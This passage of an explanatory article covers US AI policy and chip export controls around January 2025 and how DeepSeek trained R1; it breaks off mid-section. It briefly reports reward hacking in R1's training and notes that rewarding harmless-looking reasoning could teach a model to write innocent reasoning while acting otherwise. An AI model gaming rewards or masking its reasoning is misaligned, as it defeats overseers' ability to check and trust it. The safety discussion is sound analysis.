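# AI Safety in January 2025: DeepSeek R1 and the New Trump Administration

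## AI and its regulation at the start of 2025

In January 2025 the United States changed presidents and, with that, its policy on artificial intelligence (AI). Joe Biden's administration had required developers of the most advanced AI to share safety test results with the government, and had restricted the AI chips that American firms could sell to China. Donald Trump, who wanted American AI to move faster, took office on 20 January and revoked Biden's main AI order that day. The same day, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model close in ability to the best American ones, for anyone to download. Two disagreements about AI policy became urgent: whether limits on chip exports can work, and whether the evidence of danger justified safeguards before any large harm occurred. Both depend on how developers make these models and how much computation that takes.

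### How developers make a language model

A language model takes in text and produces a continuation, one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one). The first stage in making one, and the most expensive, is pretraining. The developer starts with a network full of random numbers and runs trillions of tokens of text through it. At each position a training algorithm adjusts the numbers slightly, so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, write the quantity to maximise, averaged over all the texts, as

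$$\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t=1}^{|x|}\log \pi_\theta(x^t \mid x^{<t})$$

Here $x$ is a text, $x^t$ is its $t$-th token, $x^{<t}$ is everything before that token, $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model assigns, and $\theta$ is the model's weights.

A pretrained model contains a great deal of knowledge but only continues text, so it may well follow a question with more questions. Developers therefore train it further on pairs of instructions and good responses, using the same formula as in pretraining. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model generates many answers and the training algorithm adjusts it towards those that earn a higher reward. In the version that produced GPT-4, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to predict which answer they would prefer. This prediction serves as the reward. The developer maximises the average reward minus a penalty,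 $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, which grows as the model's probabilities move away from those of an earlier reference version; $\beta$ sets how much the penalty counts. Without the penalty, training can push a model towards odd, unhelpful text that earns a high reward.

Human preference is a rather subjective signal. Mathematics and programming provide a more objective one, because developers can check a final answer against the known solution and run code against tests. Wang and colleagues describe how developers use such checks to train models to reason.

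### What o1 added, and what OpenAI announced of o3

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released an early version of its o1 model on 12 September 2024. It was a reasoning model, trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. Users had known since 2022 that a prompt such as "think step by step" improved a model's answers, and Willison's *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* treats o1 as an extension of that trick. For o1, however, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to make the steps more productive.

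OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* reported that o1 reached the 89th percentile on competitive programming questions, placed among the top 500 students in the US on a qualifying exam for the US Mathematical Olympiad, and was more accurate than people with doctorates on GPQA, a benchmark (a fixed set of questions for comparing models) in physics, biology and chemistry. These tasks all have definite right answers, so the scores are weaker evidence of how well o1 does work that is harder to check.

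OpenAI's most far-reaching finding was that o1 improved steadily with more compute (the calculation used to train or run a model), both during reinforcement learning and when answering. Until then, developers had mostly improved models by using more compute for pretraining. Now they could also get better answers from a finished model by letting it write for longer. OpenAI published few details of the method. *o1 a technical primer*, an explainer on the Alignment Forum, describes o1 as searching for solutions within its chain of thought, without a separate search program, but acknowledges that outsiders did not know exactly how it worked.

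On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced o3, a successor to o1, without releasing it, and invited outside safety researchers to apply for early access. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that earlier models had found very hard, o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much compute. On FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems, OpenAI reported a score of about 25%, where no earlier model had passed 2%. During most of January 2025 the public could use o1 but not o3. OpenAI released the full o3 in April.

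### Open weights, and why governments looked at compute

Anyone who has a model's weights can run and change it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google kept the weights of their best models private. Customers sent text to the company's servers and got text back, so the company could refuse requests, look for misuse or withdraw the model. Meta published the weights of its Llama models, and several Chinese companies published theirs. Open-weight models are easier for outsiders to study and adapt, but nobody can recall them once they are released, and a fairly small amount of further training can remove their built-in refusals.

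This is part of why regulators were interested in compute. Training a leading model took many thousands of AI chips. Because chips are physical objects with a manufacturer and a buyer, they are easier to track than weights, which are files, or methods, which spread through published papers. Nvidia designed most of these chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC made nearly all of the advanced ones. A company can also estimate a training run's compute before it starts, but nobody can test a model for dangerous abilities until the model exists.

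Compute is only a proxy for ability. Better methods produce more capable models with the same number of operations, and a limit based on training compute doesn't count the compute that a reasoning model uses while answering. The second weakness hardly mattered when the US government wrote its rules in 2022 and 2023, but it became more important after OpenAI released o1.

### The chip controls of 2022 and 2023

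Export controls are rules that require a government licence to send certain goods abroad. On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs them, restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them, mainly for military reasons. *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*, the bureau's announcement of the 2023 update, cites military planning, radar, signals intelligence and jamming, as well as facial recognition used for human rights abuses.

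The 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it exceeded limits on both calculating speed and interconnect bandwidth, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with others. Nvidia's H100, its leading AI chip, exceeded both. Nvidia then made the H800 to sell legally to Chinese customers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*, it was an H100 with its interconnect cut to 400 gigabytes a second. Training splits a large model's work across thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so slower links make it take longer, but the H800 calculated about as fast as the H100 for AI work. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, quotes the Bureau's view that such chips could "provide nearly comparable AI model training capability".

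On 17 October 2023 the Bureau dropped interconnect bandwidth as a test. Under the new rule a chip needed a licence if it exceeded either the old performance limit or a new limit on performance density, which is performance relative to the chip's area. The density limit was meant to stop companies from assembling the same computing power from smaller chips. The Bureau also exempted chips for consumer use, and extended the licence requirement to companies anywhere with a headquarters or parent company in China, so that Chinese companies could not buy chips through foreign subsidiaries.

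The update blocked sales of the H800 to China, but Chinese companies had been able to buy it legally for much of 2023, and DeepSeek was among its users. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had fast, high-bandwidth memory but far less computing power, on paper about a seventh of the H100's. It was a poor chip for training but much better for running a finished model, because the chip has to read the weights from memory for each token the model produces, and memory speed is often the limit. Reasoning models produce many tokens, so o1 had raised the value of the work the H20 did well, and in January 2025 Nvidia could still sell the chip to China without a licence.

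The Bureau had tightened other export controls in December 2024, restricting high-bandwidth memory and adding 140 entries to its list of restricted firms. It did not restrict the H20 until the spring of 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service, it then approved sales that August on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds.

### Executive Order 14110

An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies, and a later president can revoke it. On 30 October 2023, Biden signed Executive Order 14110, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). It covered jobs, civil rights, privacy and much else. Its most important provision for advanced AI was a reporting requirement based on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president collect information from industry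 for national defence.

The duty applied to "dual-use foundation models". These were broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well, or that someone could easily modify to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security. Biden's order gave three examples of such tasks:

- making it substantially easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
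- finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, as part of powerful cyberattacks;
- evading human control through deception.

A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards against misuse. Since nobody can tell in advance whether a model will have these properties, the order set a provisional compute threshold of more than $10^{26}$ operations in training, or $10^{23}$ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Owners of computing clusters had to report any that could perform $10^{20}$ operations a second, if the machines were in one data centre and connected by fast enough links. Reaching that speed takes roughly 100,000 H100s at the precision common in training. Such a cluster would need about twelve days to reach $10^{26}$ operations at its theoretical maximum, and several weeks in practice.

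A company above the threshold had to tell the government what training it was doing or planning, who held the model's weights, and how it protected them from theft. It also had to report the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. Until the government issued standards for these tests, companies had to report the results of any tests they had already run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy itself. The reporting section gave no agency the power to block or delay a model, so some critics overstated its power when they called it a licensing system.

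Much of the rest of the order assigned work to federal agencies. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets technical standards, had 270 days to write guidelines for safe development and red-teaming, and to start developing benchmarks for harmful capabilities. The Department of Energy had to build tools to test whether models could help with nuclear, chemical or biological threats. Other agencies had to assess the risks of AI in critical infrastructure such as the electric grid. Two days after Biden signed the order, his administration announced the US AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department set up inside NIST to do much of the testing. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily agreed to let the institute examine new models before and after release.

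The institute's announcement coincided with the first AI Safety Summit, which the British government held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration there on the risks of the most advanced AI. The summit also led to an international scientific report under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The interim version was the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, from Britain's own AI safety institute (AISI), and the full version followed in January 2025.

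### What was in force by January 2025

In practice, the order had required less of companies than its text might suggest. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) said that developers of the most powerful systems "now must share" vital information, especially safety test results. This duty had taken the form of a single mandatory survey, which the Bureau of Industry and Security sent on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing such models or planning to.

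The Bureau had proposed a standing reporting duty but had not issued a final rule when Biden left office. Under the proposal, published in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September, companies would notify the Bureau every quarter of any training run above $10^{26}$ operations planned for the next six months, and answer its questions within 30 days. The proposal's definition of training included reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, but not the compute used to answer queries. The Bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and noted that the model threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". It took comments until 11 October. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, still listed the rule as unfinished in November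 2024.

The Commerce Department had also published, but not finalized, a plan to make American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models. NIST had finished its main guidance on generative AI in July 2024, but companies were free to ignore it. So when Trump revoked the order, the government lost compulsory reporting that had consisted of a single survey, along with the authority to make that reporting more regular. Some of the order's tasks later came back. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Executive Order 14409 of 2026 resembles the earlier order in places and expands voluntary national security oversight of advanced models. Like the earlier order, it does not establish formal licensing.

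### The events of January 2025

The dates of the presidential orders follow the notes to the U.S. Code's *Definitions*.

- 13 January: the Commerce Department announces the diffusion rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips and some model weights.
- 14 January: Biden signs Executive Order 14141, on data centres and electricity for AI.
- 20 January: Trump takes office and revokes Executive Order 14110; DeepSeek releases R1.
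- 21 January: Trump announces Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre venture of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle.
- 23 January: Trump signs Executive Order 14179, on American leadership in AI; Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) launch *Humanity's Last Exam*, a benchmark of expert questions.
- 24 January: the same team submits the benchmark's paper to the preprint server arXiv.
- 27 January: Nvidia's shares fall by about 17% as investors react to DeepSeek.
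- 29 January: Bengio and colleagues publish the first full International AI Safety Report.

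## Biden's chip export rule, Trump's AI orders and Stargate

A week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have let the US government decide how much AI computing power most countries could buy. Three days after taking office, Trump made "global AI dominance" national policy and told officials to look for Biden-era AI measures to undo. Biden's officials thought the government should know who has the most powerful AI and set conditions on it, while Trump's thought such conditions would slow down the United States, which they believed had to lead in AI.

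### Why the Biden administration wanted worldwide licensing

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the full text of the diffusion rule, begins its argument with government experts' prediction that the next generation of models, trained with about $10^{26}$ operations, would make serious threats to national security much easier to carry out. Its examples include cyberattacks, and chemical or biological weapons built by people without specialist training.

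A hostile government or terrorist group could get such a model by stealing its weights, or by training its own on thousands of advanced chips. Most of those chips depended on American technology, so the US government had some control over both routes. Its earlier chip controls focused on China and other countries of concern, but the press reported that Chinese companies were buying restricted chips through subsidiaries abroad. With worldwide licensing, the Bureau could see where large numbers of chips were going and set conditions before they shipped.

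The Bureau also wanted to keep the largest clusters and the most advanced weights in the United States and closely allied countries at first, so that researchers would have time to study the risks of each generation of models and develop protections before it spread. This is probably the best argument for the rule, because a delay can be useful even if China eventually catches up. But it depends on training compute being a fair guide to what a model can do, and on the best open-weight models staying behind the best closed ones. The Bureau believed both in January 2025, though it said it would consider better measures of ability if they appeared.

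### How the diffusion rule worked

The rule measured chips by "total processing performance", or TPP. Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025), a law firm's summary, gives the definition:

$$\text{TPP} = 2 \times \text{MacTOPS} \times \text{bit length}$$

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add operations that the chip performs each second, in trillions, and bit length is the size of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 990 trillion such operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. Any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needed a licence for export to any country, as did some less powerful chips with a high performance density. What happened next depended on where the buyer was, and where it and its parent company had their headquarters:

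- **The United States and 18 allies.** These were Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. Their companies could buy unlimited chips without a licence. They had to certify that they would not pass the chips to outsiders, or rent outsiders enough computing power to train a model above the rule's weights threshold.
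- **Countries under a US arms embargo, and Macau.** This group of about two dozen included China, Russia and Iran. The existing restrictions stayed, and the Bureau would normally refuse a licence.
- **Everyone else.** Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025) counts about 150 countries here. As Fortune (2025) noted, they included close partners such as Israel, Mexico, Poland and Switzerland. Each country had a cap of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s.

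The cap had several exceptions. Take an imaginary Polish company that wants to buy H100s from an American seller in the spring of 2025, once the rule applies:

| Order | Total TPP | What the company needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 chips | 23.7 million | No licence. The limit for small orders is 26.9 million per buyer per year, and the seller must notify the Bureau. |
| 10,000 chips | 158 million | A licence. The Bureau presumes approval, and the order uses a fifth of Poland's cap. |
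| 60,000 chips | 948 million | Approval as a trusted data-centre operator, because the order exceeds Poland's entire cap. |

If the Bureau approved the company as a trusted operator, the company would get its own allowance in Poland. Its chips would no longer count towards the national cap, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains. The allowance was 949.5 million TPP in the second quarter of 2025, just enough for the order of 60,000 chips, and rose to 5,064 million in 2027, or about 320,000 H100s. The Bureau set these figures to keep each company roughly a year behind the clusters it expected the most advanced models to need. In return for approval, the company would have to meet American standards for data security, vet its staff and supply chain, and disclose any business with Chinese military bodies.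 Poland's government could separately get the national cap doubled by giving Washington security assurances.

The Polish company might instead rent computing power from an American cloud provider. A provider from the United States or one of the 18 allies could apply for a single approval to build data centres almost anywhere outside the embargoed countries. It could place up to 25% of its total computing power outside the allied group, but no more than 7% in any one country there. American providers also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States.

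The rule was also the first to control model weights. Exporting the weights of a closed model trained with $10^{26}$ or more operations would require a licence. This included models that foreign companies trained on chips subject to American export law. Companies from the United States and the 18 allies could store such weights outside the embargoed countries without a licence if they met security conditions. The Bureau would refuse everyone else's applications by default. The rule put no new limits on using the models over the internet, wherever the customer was.

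The rule exempted open-weight models. It also exempted any closed model weaker than the best open one, since nobody would have reason to steal a model worse than one they could download. A strong open release from any country would therefore loosen the American control automatically. The Bureau knew of no open model above the threshold at the time, and judged that the benefits of publishing weights outweighed the risks for now.

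### Objections from chip makers

Nvidia attacked the rule the day it came out. Its head of government affairs, Ned Finkle, said the regulation ran to more than 200 pages, had been drafted in secret, and would weaken American companies without improving security. He also complained that it covered technology found in ordinary gaming computers. That complaint was weak, because the Bureau had extended an existing exemption so that companies could export advanced chips without a licence to any country outside the embargoed group, provided the chips were not designed or marketed for data centres.

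The complaint about the process was stronger. John Neuffer, head of the Semiconductor Industry Association, objected that the government was rushing out such a large change "without any meaningful input from industry", Mobile World Live reported. The Bureau had used a legal exemption to issue the rule without taking public comment first. It took comments afterwards and gave companies until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, so the next administration would in practice decide whether they had to.

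The economic objection was that limits on American chips would push other countries towards other suppliers. Nvidia had an interest in saying so, since it earned more abroad than at home, according to Fortune. But Brookings made the same argument, and Microsoft and Oracle lobbied against the rule even though its terms for cloud providers favoured American firms. The Bureau answered that small buyers needed no licence and trustworthy large ones could get approval. That covers most individual purchases, but it is less reassuring to a government planning a national AI industry, because Washington could change the country's allowance at an annual review. The rule also divided the European Union's single market, since only ten of the 27 members were in the favoured group. How much the rule would have harmed the United States depends on how soon Chinese companies could offer comparable chips, a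 question that became more pressing once DeepSeek released R1.

### Trump's first orders

Executive Order 14148, which Trump signed on 20 January, revoked dozens of Biden's orders and memoranda, including his main AI order, Executive Order 14110, listed in paragraph (ggg). The diffusion rule remained in place because its legal basis was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), followed on 23 January. It set a national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security, and called for AI systems free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". Three senior White House advisers had to review everything agencies had done under Executive Order 14110 and identify any measures that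 stood in the way of the new policy. Agencies would then suspend, revise or rescind those measures as the law allowed, and grant every available exemption in the meantime. The White House budget office had 60 days to revise its guidance on how agencies use and buy AI, and the advisers had 180 days to produce an action plan.

The word "safety" does not appear in the order, and "safe" appears only in the title of Biden's Executive Order 14110, which Trump had revoked. The White House did not say which of Biden's measures had slowed anyone down. Compulsory reporting under 14110 had amounted to one survey, so it can hardly have burdened developers much.

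The White House made the argument more fully in a July 2025 executive order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*. It said the United States must get other countries to adopt American AI technology, standards and governance models, both to strengthen its alliances and to stay ahead. On this view, a country that buys American chips and models comes to depend on them and has less reason to buy from China. Restrictions at home or abroad would weaken that influence, and would do little for safety if a rival without them built the most powerful systems instead. Biden's officials also wanted American technology to spread, but worried more about who would use it.

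### Stargate

On 21 January Trump announced Stargate at the White House with the heads of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle. The company would build data centres for OpenAI. Its fourth investor was MGX, a technology fund backed by Abu Dhabi. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, would handle the finance and OpenAI the operations. The investors promised to spend $500 billion over four years, including $100 billion immediately. For comparison, Microsoft had said that month that it would spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in its current financial year.

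None of this was government money, though Trump offered to use emergency powers to help the companies get electricity. Construction of the first site, in Abilene, Texas, had begun before he took office, so the announcement is poor evidence that his policies had produced new investment.

Elon Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and now ran a competitor, wrote within hours that the backers did not have the money and that SoftBank had secured well under $10 billion. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said Musk was wrong. Musk was not neutral, as he was also suing OpenAI, but it was reasonable to ask where the money would come from, because OpenAI had expected to lose about $5 billion in 2024 on revenue of $3.7 billion. Six months after the announcement, the Wall Street Journal reported that the venture had not yet completed a deal for any data centre.

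Most of the building then went ahead under a contract between OpenAI and Oracle instead. Oracle would supply 4.5 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, and OpenAI would pay for it over several years. In September 2025 the companies named five more American sites and said they now planned nearly 7 gigawatts in total, at more than $400 billion over three years. The first buildings at Abilene were running by the end of that month. By then "Stargate" was mostly a name for OpenAI's whole data-centre programme, and much of the $500 billion depended on what OpenAI would earn later.

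### Where the two administrations agreed

Biden had signed his own order on data centres a week before the Stargate announcement. Executive Order 14141, the White House's *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), has much in common with Trump's policy. Its stated aim was to keep the most advanced AI in the United States and stay ahead of competitors. The Departments of Defense and Energy would each look for at least three federal sites to lease to AI companies, which would pay all construction costs. Construction was meant to start by January 2026, with the sites at full capacity by the end of 2027.

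Biden's plan differed in its conditions. A company leasing a site would have to secure enough new clean power to match the data centre's use hour by hour, and sign an agreement with the US AI Safety Institute to help evaluate the models developed or run there for national security and other significant risks. No law required AI developers to help with such evaluations, so Biden's officials made it a condition of leasing federal land.

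Trump left this order in force for six months, then revoked it on 23 July 2025 when he signed his own order on data-centre permits. The new order kept the plans to use federal land and speed up approvals, but dropped the clean power requirement and the testing agreement, and promoted gas, coal and nuclear power. The same week, the Energy Department chose four of its sites for AI data centres. Both presidents wanted private companies to build very large data centres in America quickly, but they disagreed about what the public should get in return.

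### What replaced Biden's policies

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Bureau announced that it would rescind the diffusion rule and not enforce it in the meantime. It promised a replacement, according to a note added to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). For the next year and a half, it relied on older controls and individual deals. In November 2025, for instance, the Commerce Department let state-backed companies in Abu Dhabi and Saudi Arabia each buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips.

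The action plan appeared on 23 July 2025. Arnold & Porter's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) describes its three parts, on innovation, infrastructure and international policy, and the three executive orders Trump signed with it. The orders covered data-centre permits, exports, and what the administration called "woke AI" in government. The plan was less hostile to safety work than the January order might have suggested. It recommended that the government test advanced models for national security risks and fund research into how models work and how to control them. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS (2025), a Washington research group, saw a tension in the foreign policy section, because allies already nervous about depending on American cloud companies might not welcome an invitation to build on American AI from a government that talked of dominance. The export programme opened to company proposals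 in April 2026.

In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He criticised the use of national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, but the centre continued to test models by voluntary agreement. Its focus narrowed to risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and it also began assessing Chinese models.

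The administration next turned to state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate had voted 99 to 1 against a proposal to block them. Trump tried to do part of what the proposal intended without Congress by signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so the effect depended on court rulings and on how much the states wanted the funding.

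On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) describes the order as a major change of direction. It was a change from January 2025, when the White House spoke of AI policy only in terms of barriers. But the scheme is voluntary, and the government cannot approve or block a release, as Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) points out. Biden's order had not allowed the government to block releases either, but it had made reporting compulsory. Officials finished the detailed testing framework in August. They had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*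 (2026), so outsiders could not judge how demanding it was.

The Bureau replaced the diffusion rule in November 2026, amid concern that advanced chips were still reaching China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the new rule's main terms. Data centres abroad now need a licence for advanced chips if they provide "significant" computing power to companies from China or other embargoed countries. The Bureau also requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, unless the buyer is an American company that meets its conditions. It formally repealed the diffusion rule at the same time, according to an investment newsletter, Gayed's *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026). The new rule applies to particular countries and customers, so it is much narrower than Biden's,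 which required a licence for the whole world. But Biden's caps had covered all five of those countries, and the Bureau singled them out for a reason it had already given in January 2025, the risk that chips would end up in China.

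## DeepSeek R1 and the dispute over chip export controls

DeepSeek's R1 appeared 130 days after the first version of OpenAI's o1 and scored about as well as the full o1 in mathematics. It did so although US rules had limited which chips the Chinese company could buy. DeepSeek also published its method, whereas OpenAI had mostly kept its own secret. Supporters and opponents of export controls both took R1 as evidence that they were right.

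### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

DeepSeek began by making an experimental model called R1-Zero from V3-Base, the pretrained version of a model it had released in December 2024. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the researchers skipped the usual training on example responses and went straight to reinforcement learning, because they suspected that human examples would limit the strategies the model could find.

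DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on mathematics, programming and logic questions with answers that a computer could check. The model received one reward for a correct final answer and another for putting its reasoning and answer between the right markers, but neither reward depended on the quality of the reasoning.

For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. An algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO) then compared each answer with the rest of its group. If $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, and $G$ is the number of answers, the answer's "advantage" is

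$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and all 16 have the correct format. The format reward is the same for every answer and cancels out, so we can count a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each right answer gets an advantage of $0.75/0.433 \approx +1.73$, and each wrong one gets $-0.25/0.433 \approx -0.58$. The algorithm makes the text of the right answers more likely and the text of the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these numbers. It also limits the size of each update and penalises drift from a reference model.

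If only one answer had been right, its advantage would have been about +3.87, so a rare success on a hard question has a large effect. If all 16 answers are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing about correctness from that question.

The usual alternative to GRPO, proximal policy optimization, trains a second network of similar size to predict the reward, and judges each answer against that prediction. The second network takes a lot of memory, and the reward is hard to predict when a model may reverse its reasoning halfway through. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (Wang and Kantarcioglu, 2025) says GRPO can do about as well without the second network.

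R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million answers in training. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest for strong high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also became much longer, and words such as "wait", "check" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common. Nobody had programmed the model to check its work. Answers that included checks were presumably right more often, so training reinforced the habit. But V3-Base had already been trained on a great deal of worked mathematics and code from the web, and DeepSeek's explanation is that reinforcement learning selected good solutions from those the base model could already produce.

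### How R1-Zero became R1

R1-Zero was hard to read. It sometimes switched between English and Chinese within one chain of reasoning, and it was weak at tasks such as writing. DeepSeek therefore trained R1 in four stages:

1. It fine-tuned V3-Base on thousands of examples of readable reasoning. These came from correct R1-Zero answers, which people and a language model had rewritten in a conversational style.
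2. It repeated the reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, with an extra reward for keeping to one language.
3. It fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples. Some 600,000 were reasoning answers from the second stage, and the rest covered writing, translation and other general tasks.
4. It used reinforcement learning again, now also rewarding answers that two other models scored as helpful or harmless.

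The first stage reduced the AIME score to 59.0%, and the later stages raised it to 79.8%. The language reward was the share of words in the intended language. When DeepSeek tested this reward on a smaller model, mathematics scores held steady and coding scores fell slightly.

In the fourth stage, DeepSeek ran into reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what its developers want. The helpfulness score kept rising while results on programming problems got worse. DeepSeek limited the damage by using these rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps. It did not have this problem when fixed rules could grade the answers, but such rules are hard to write for essays or advice, and DeepSeek called this an open problem.

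Readable reasoning matters for safety because people or other programs can check it for mistakes, cheating or plans to deceive. OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning from users, while R1 displayed its own. The language reward shows that making reasoning readable can lower performance somewhat, so a developer who cares only about scores has a reason to give up readability. Readable reasoning can also mislead. DeepSeek shaped R1's first-person style partly to please users, and acknowledged that the style might lead them to trust the model too much. DeepSeek's harmlessness reward covered the reasoning as well as the answer, which could teach a model to write innocent-looking reasoning without changing what it does.

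### How R1 compared with o1

Guo and colleagues took o1's scores from OpenAI's own reports because the model was difficult to access from China. DeepSeek and OpenAI may therefore have run the tests somewhat differently.

| Benchmark | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (contest mathematics) | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| GPQA Diamond (doctoral-level science) | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| Codeforces (programming contests, rating) | 2,029 | 2,061 |
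| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 49.2% | 48.9% |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code in several languages) | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| SimpleQA (factual questions) | 30.1% | 47.0% |

The AIME difference is less than a fifth of one problem out of 30, so it is best treated as a tie. R1 was clearly behind in factual knowledge and in one of the two tests of practical coding. It had caught up with the best American reasoning model on sale, but OpenAI had already announced a better one, o3. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) goes as far as to say that no one used R1 for economically valuable work.

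### What R1 cost

The cost of about $6 million that most people quoted in January 2025 was for V3, the base model. Training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens took 2.788 million hours on H800 chips, which comes to $5.6 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Turning V3 into R1, including training R1-Zero, took 147,000 H800 hours, or $294,000 at the same rent. DeepSeek published this figure only in September 2025, as Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* describes.

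Neither figure includes salaries, failed runs or earlier research. Bank of America called the V3 figure misleading for this reason, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, cites reports that DeepSeek as a company had about 50,000 chips from Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, H800 and H20. He could not confirm the reports, but put the chips' price at around $1 billion. R1's training used 512 chips at a time.

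V3 still took little compute to train for its quality. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token, because it sends each token to a few specialised parts of the network. Its training took about $3 \times 10^{24}$ operations, by the standard estimate of six operations per active parameter per token. That is about a thirtieth of the $10^{26}$ threshold for Biden's reporting requirement, so a regulator relying on that threshold would have missed V3.

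### The market fall of 27 January

On Monday 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell by about 17%, cutting roughly $590 billion from its market value, then the largest one-day loss for any company. The Nasdaq index fell by more than 3%. The common explanation was that investors had concluded good models needed far fewer chips than they had thought.

The timing is odd, because DeepSeek had published V3's cost in December and R1 had been out for a week. The publicity was new. NBC DFW reported that DeepSeek's app had reached the top of Apple's App Store. Amodei suspected that R1 drew so much attention partly because people enjoyed watching it reason.

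He found the fall in Nvidia's shares baffling. In his view, when training becomes cheaper, companies spend the savings on better models, so demand for chips doesn't fall. Events have supported him so far. Nvidia's shares regained about 9% the next day, and in July 2025 it became the first company worth $4 trillion. The research group Epoch AI found that the computing capacity the world adds each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

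### Brookings and Amodei on the chip controls

Two essays published on 29 January drew opposite lessons from R1. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argues that the controls may have sped up Chinese AI, because DeepSeek's engineers had to learn to use their chips efficiently while American companies could solve problems by buying more. Once China could make its own advanced chips, it would have both the hardware and the better methods. The essay also points to a black market in restricted chips and to Chinese companies' remote use of chips in other countries.

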